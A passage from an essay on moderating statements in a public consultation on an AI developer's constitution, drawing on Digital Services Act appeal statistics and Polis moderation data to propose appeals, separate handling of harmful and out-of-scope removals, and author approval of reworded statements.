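People whose statements are removed are often best placed to spot a mistake, but they first have to hear of the removal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. In *E-004335/2025*, an answer on behalf of the European Commission, Virkkunen (2026) presents these safeguards as protection against over-removal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions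 that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts full or partial reversals in 39 per cent of 45 million complaints for the second half of 2025, though the platforms reported those figures themselves and a few large companies dominate them.

Appeals evidently correct many decisions, but a 30 per cent reversal rate isn't an error rate for all removals, because users choose which ones to contest. These figures also don't show that platforms make fewer initial mistakes when users can appeal.

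Independent bodies can also review a platform's decision. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But platforms need not carry out these rulings. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that its decisions are non-binding and that it is still pressing platforms to tell it consistently whether they have complied. If a developer could ignore appeal rulings in a constitution process, it would still control which demands on itself the public sees.

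Timing appeals is harder in a consultation than on a social network. The median conversation in Gelauff's study lasted 11 days, and only about 8.5 per cent of participants are known to have come back for a second session. A notice on the website would miss most authors, so the organiser would need their email addresses or other contact details. Appeals must also end early enough for restored statements to collect votes. If 852 statements were removed and a tenth of their authors appealed, someone would have to decide roughly 85 appeals in a few days, which is manageable. However, confident writers are probably more likely to appeal than people who assume the moderator was right.

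### Handling harm and scope separately

Many organisers put all grounds for removal in one list, as the University of Melbourne does. Listing harmful statements separately from out-of-scope ones would make mistakes easier to find and correct. A threat may need to be removed at once, while an irrelevant proposal can wait for a second opinion. The reviewers also need different knowledge. People from the groups concerned can help judge whether a statement is demeaning, but someone who knows the AI system has to judge whether the system could follow a proposed rule.

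The organiser can safely publish most statements removed as out of scope and pass them on to whoever could act on them. The UK Parliament suggests other ways for rejected petitioners to raise their issue when it can. A developer could likewise send proposals about price or stored data to the staff responsible and publish their replies. The proposals still wouldn't go to a vote, but the public could see them. If a statement is both out of scope and offensive, the moderator should record both reasons, or a removal for offensiveness could look like a routine scope decision.

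### Asking the author to approve a new wording

A Polis moderator can reword a statement by rejecting it and adding a new version as a seed. The data don't link the two versions, but Gelauff found signs of the practice. Of the seeds that organisers added during a conversation, 9.8 per cent were near-duplicates of a participant's earlier statement, compared with 0.2 per cent of the statements that participants wrote afterwards. The pattern appeared in 26 of the 70 conversations he could check, though some pairs may be coincidences.

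The author should see the new wording before voters do. The moderator could propose a version and give the author a day or two to accept it, change it, or ask for a decision on the original. This would catch polite rewrites that drop the author's point, whether a person or a language model produced them. It would also delay the vote on that statement, and many authors would never reply. If the author doesn't reply, the organiser could show the new version but mark it in the data as unapproved, next to the original text. Gelauff recommends that platforms record how statements derive from one another, which would let outsiders compare the versions.
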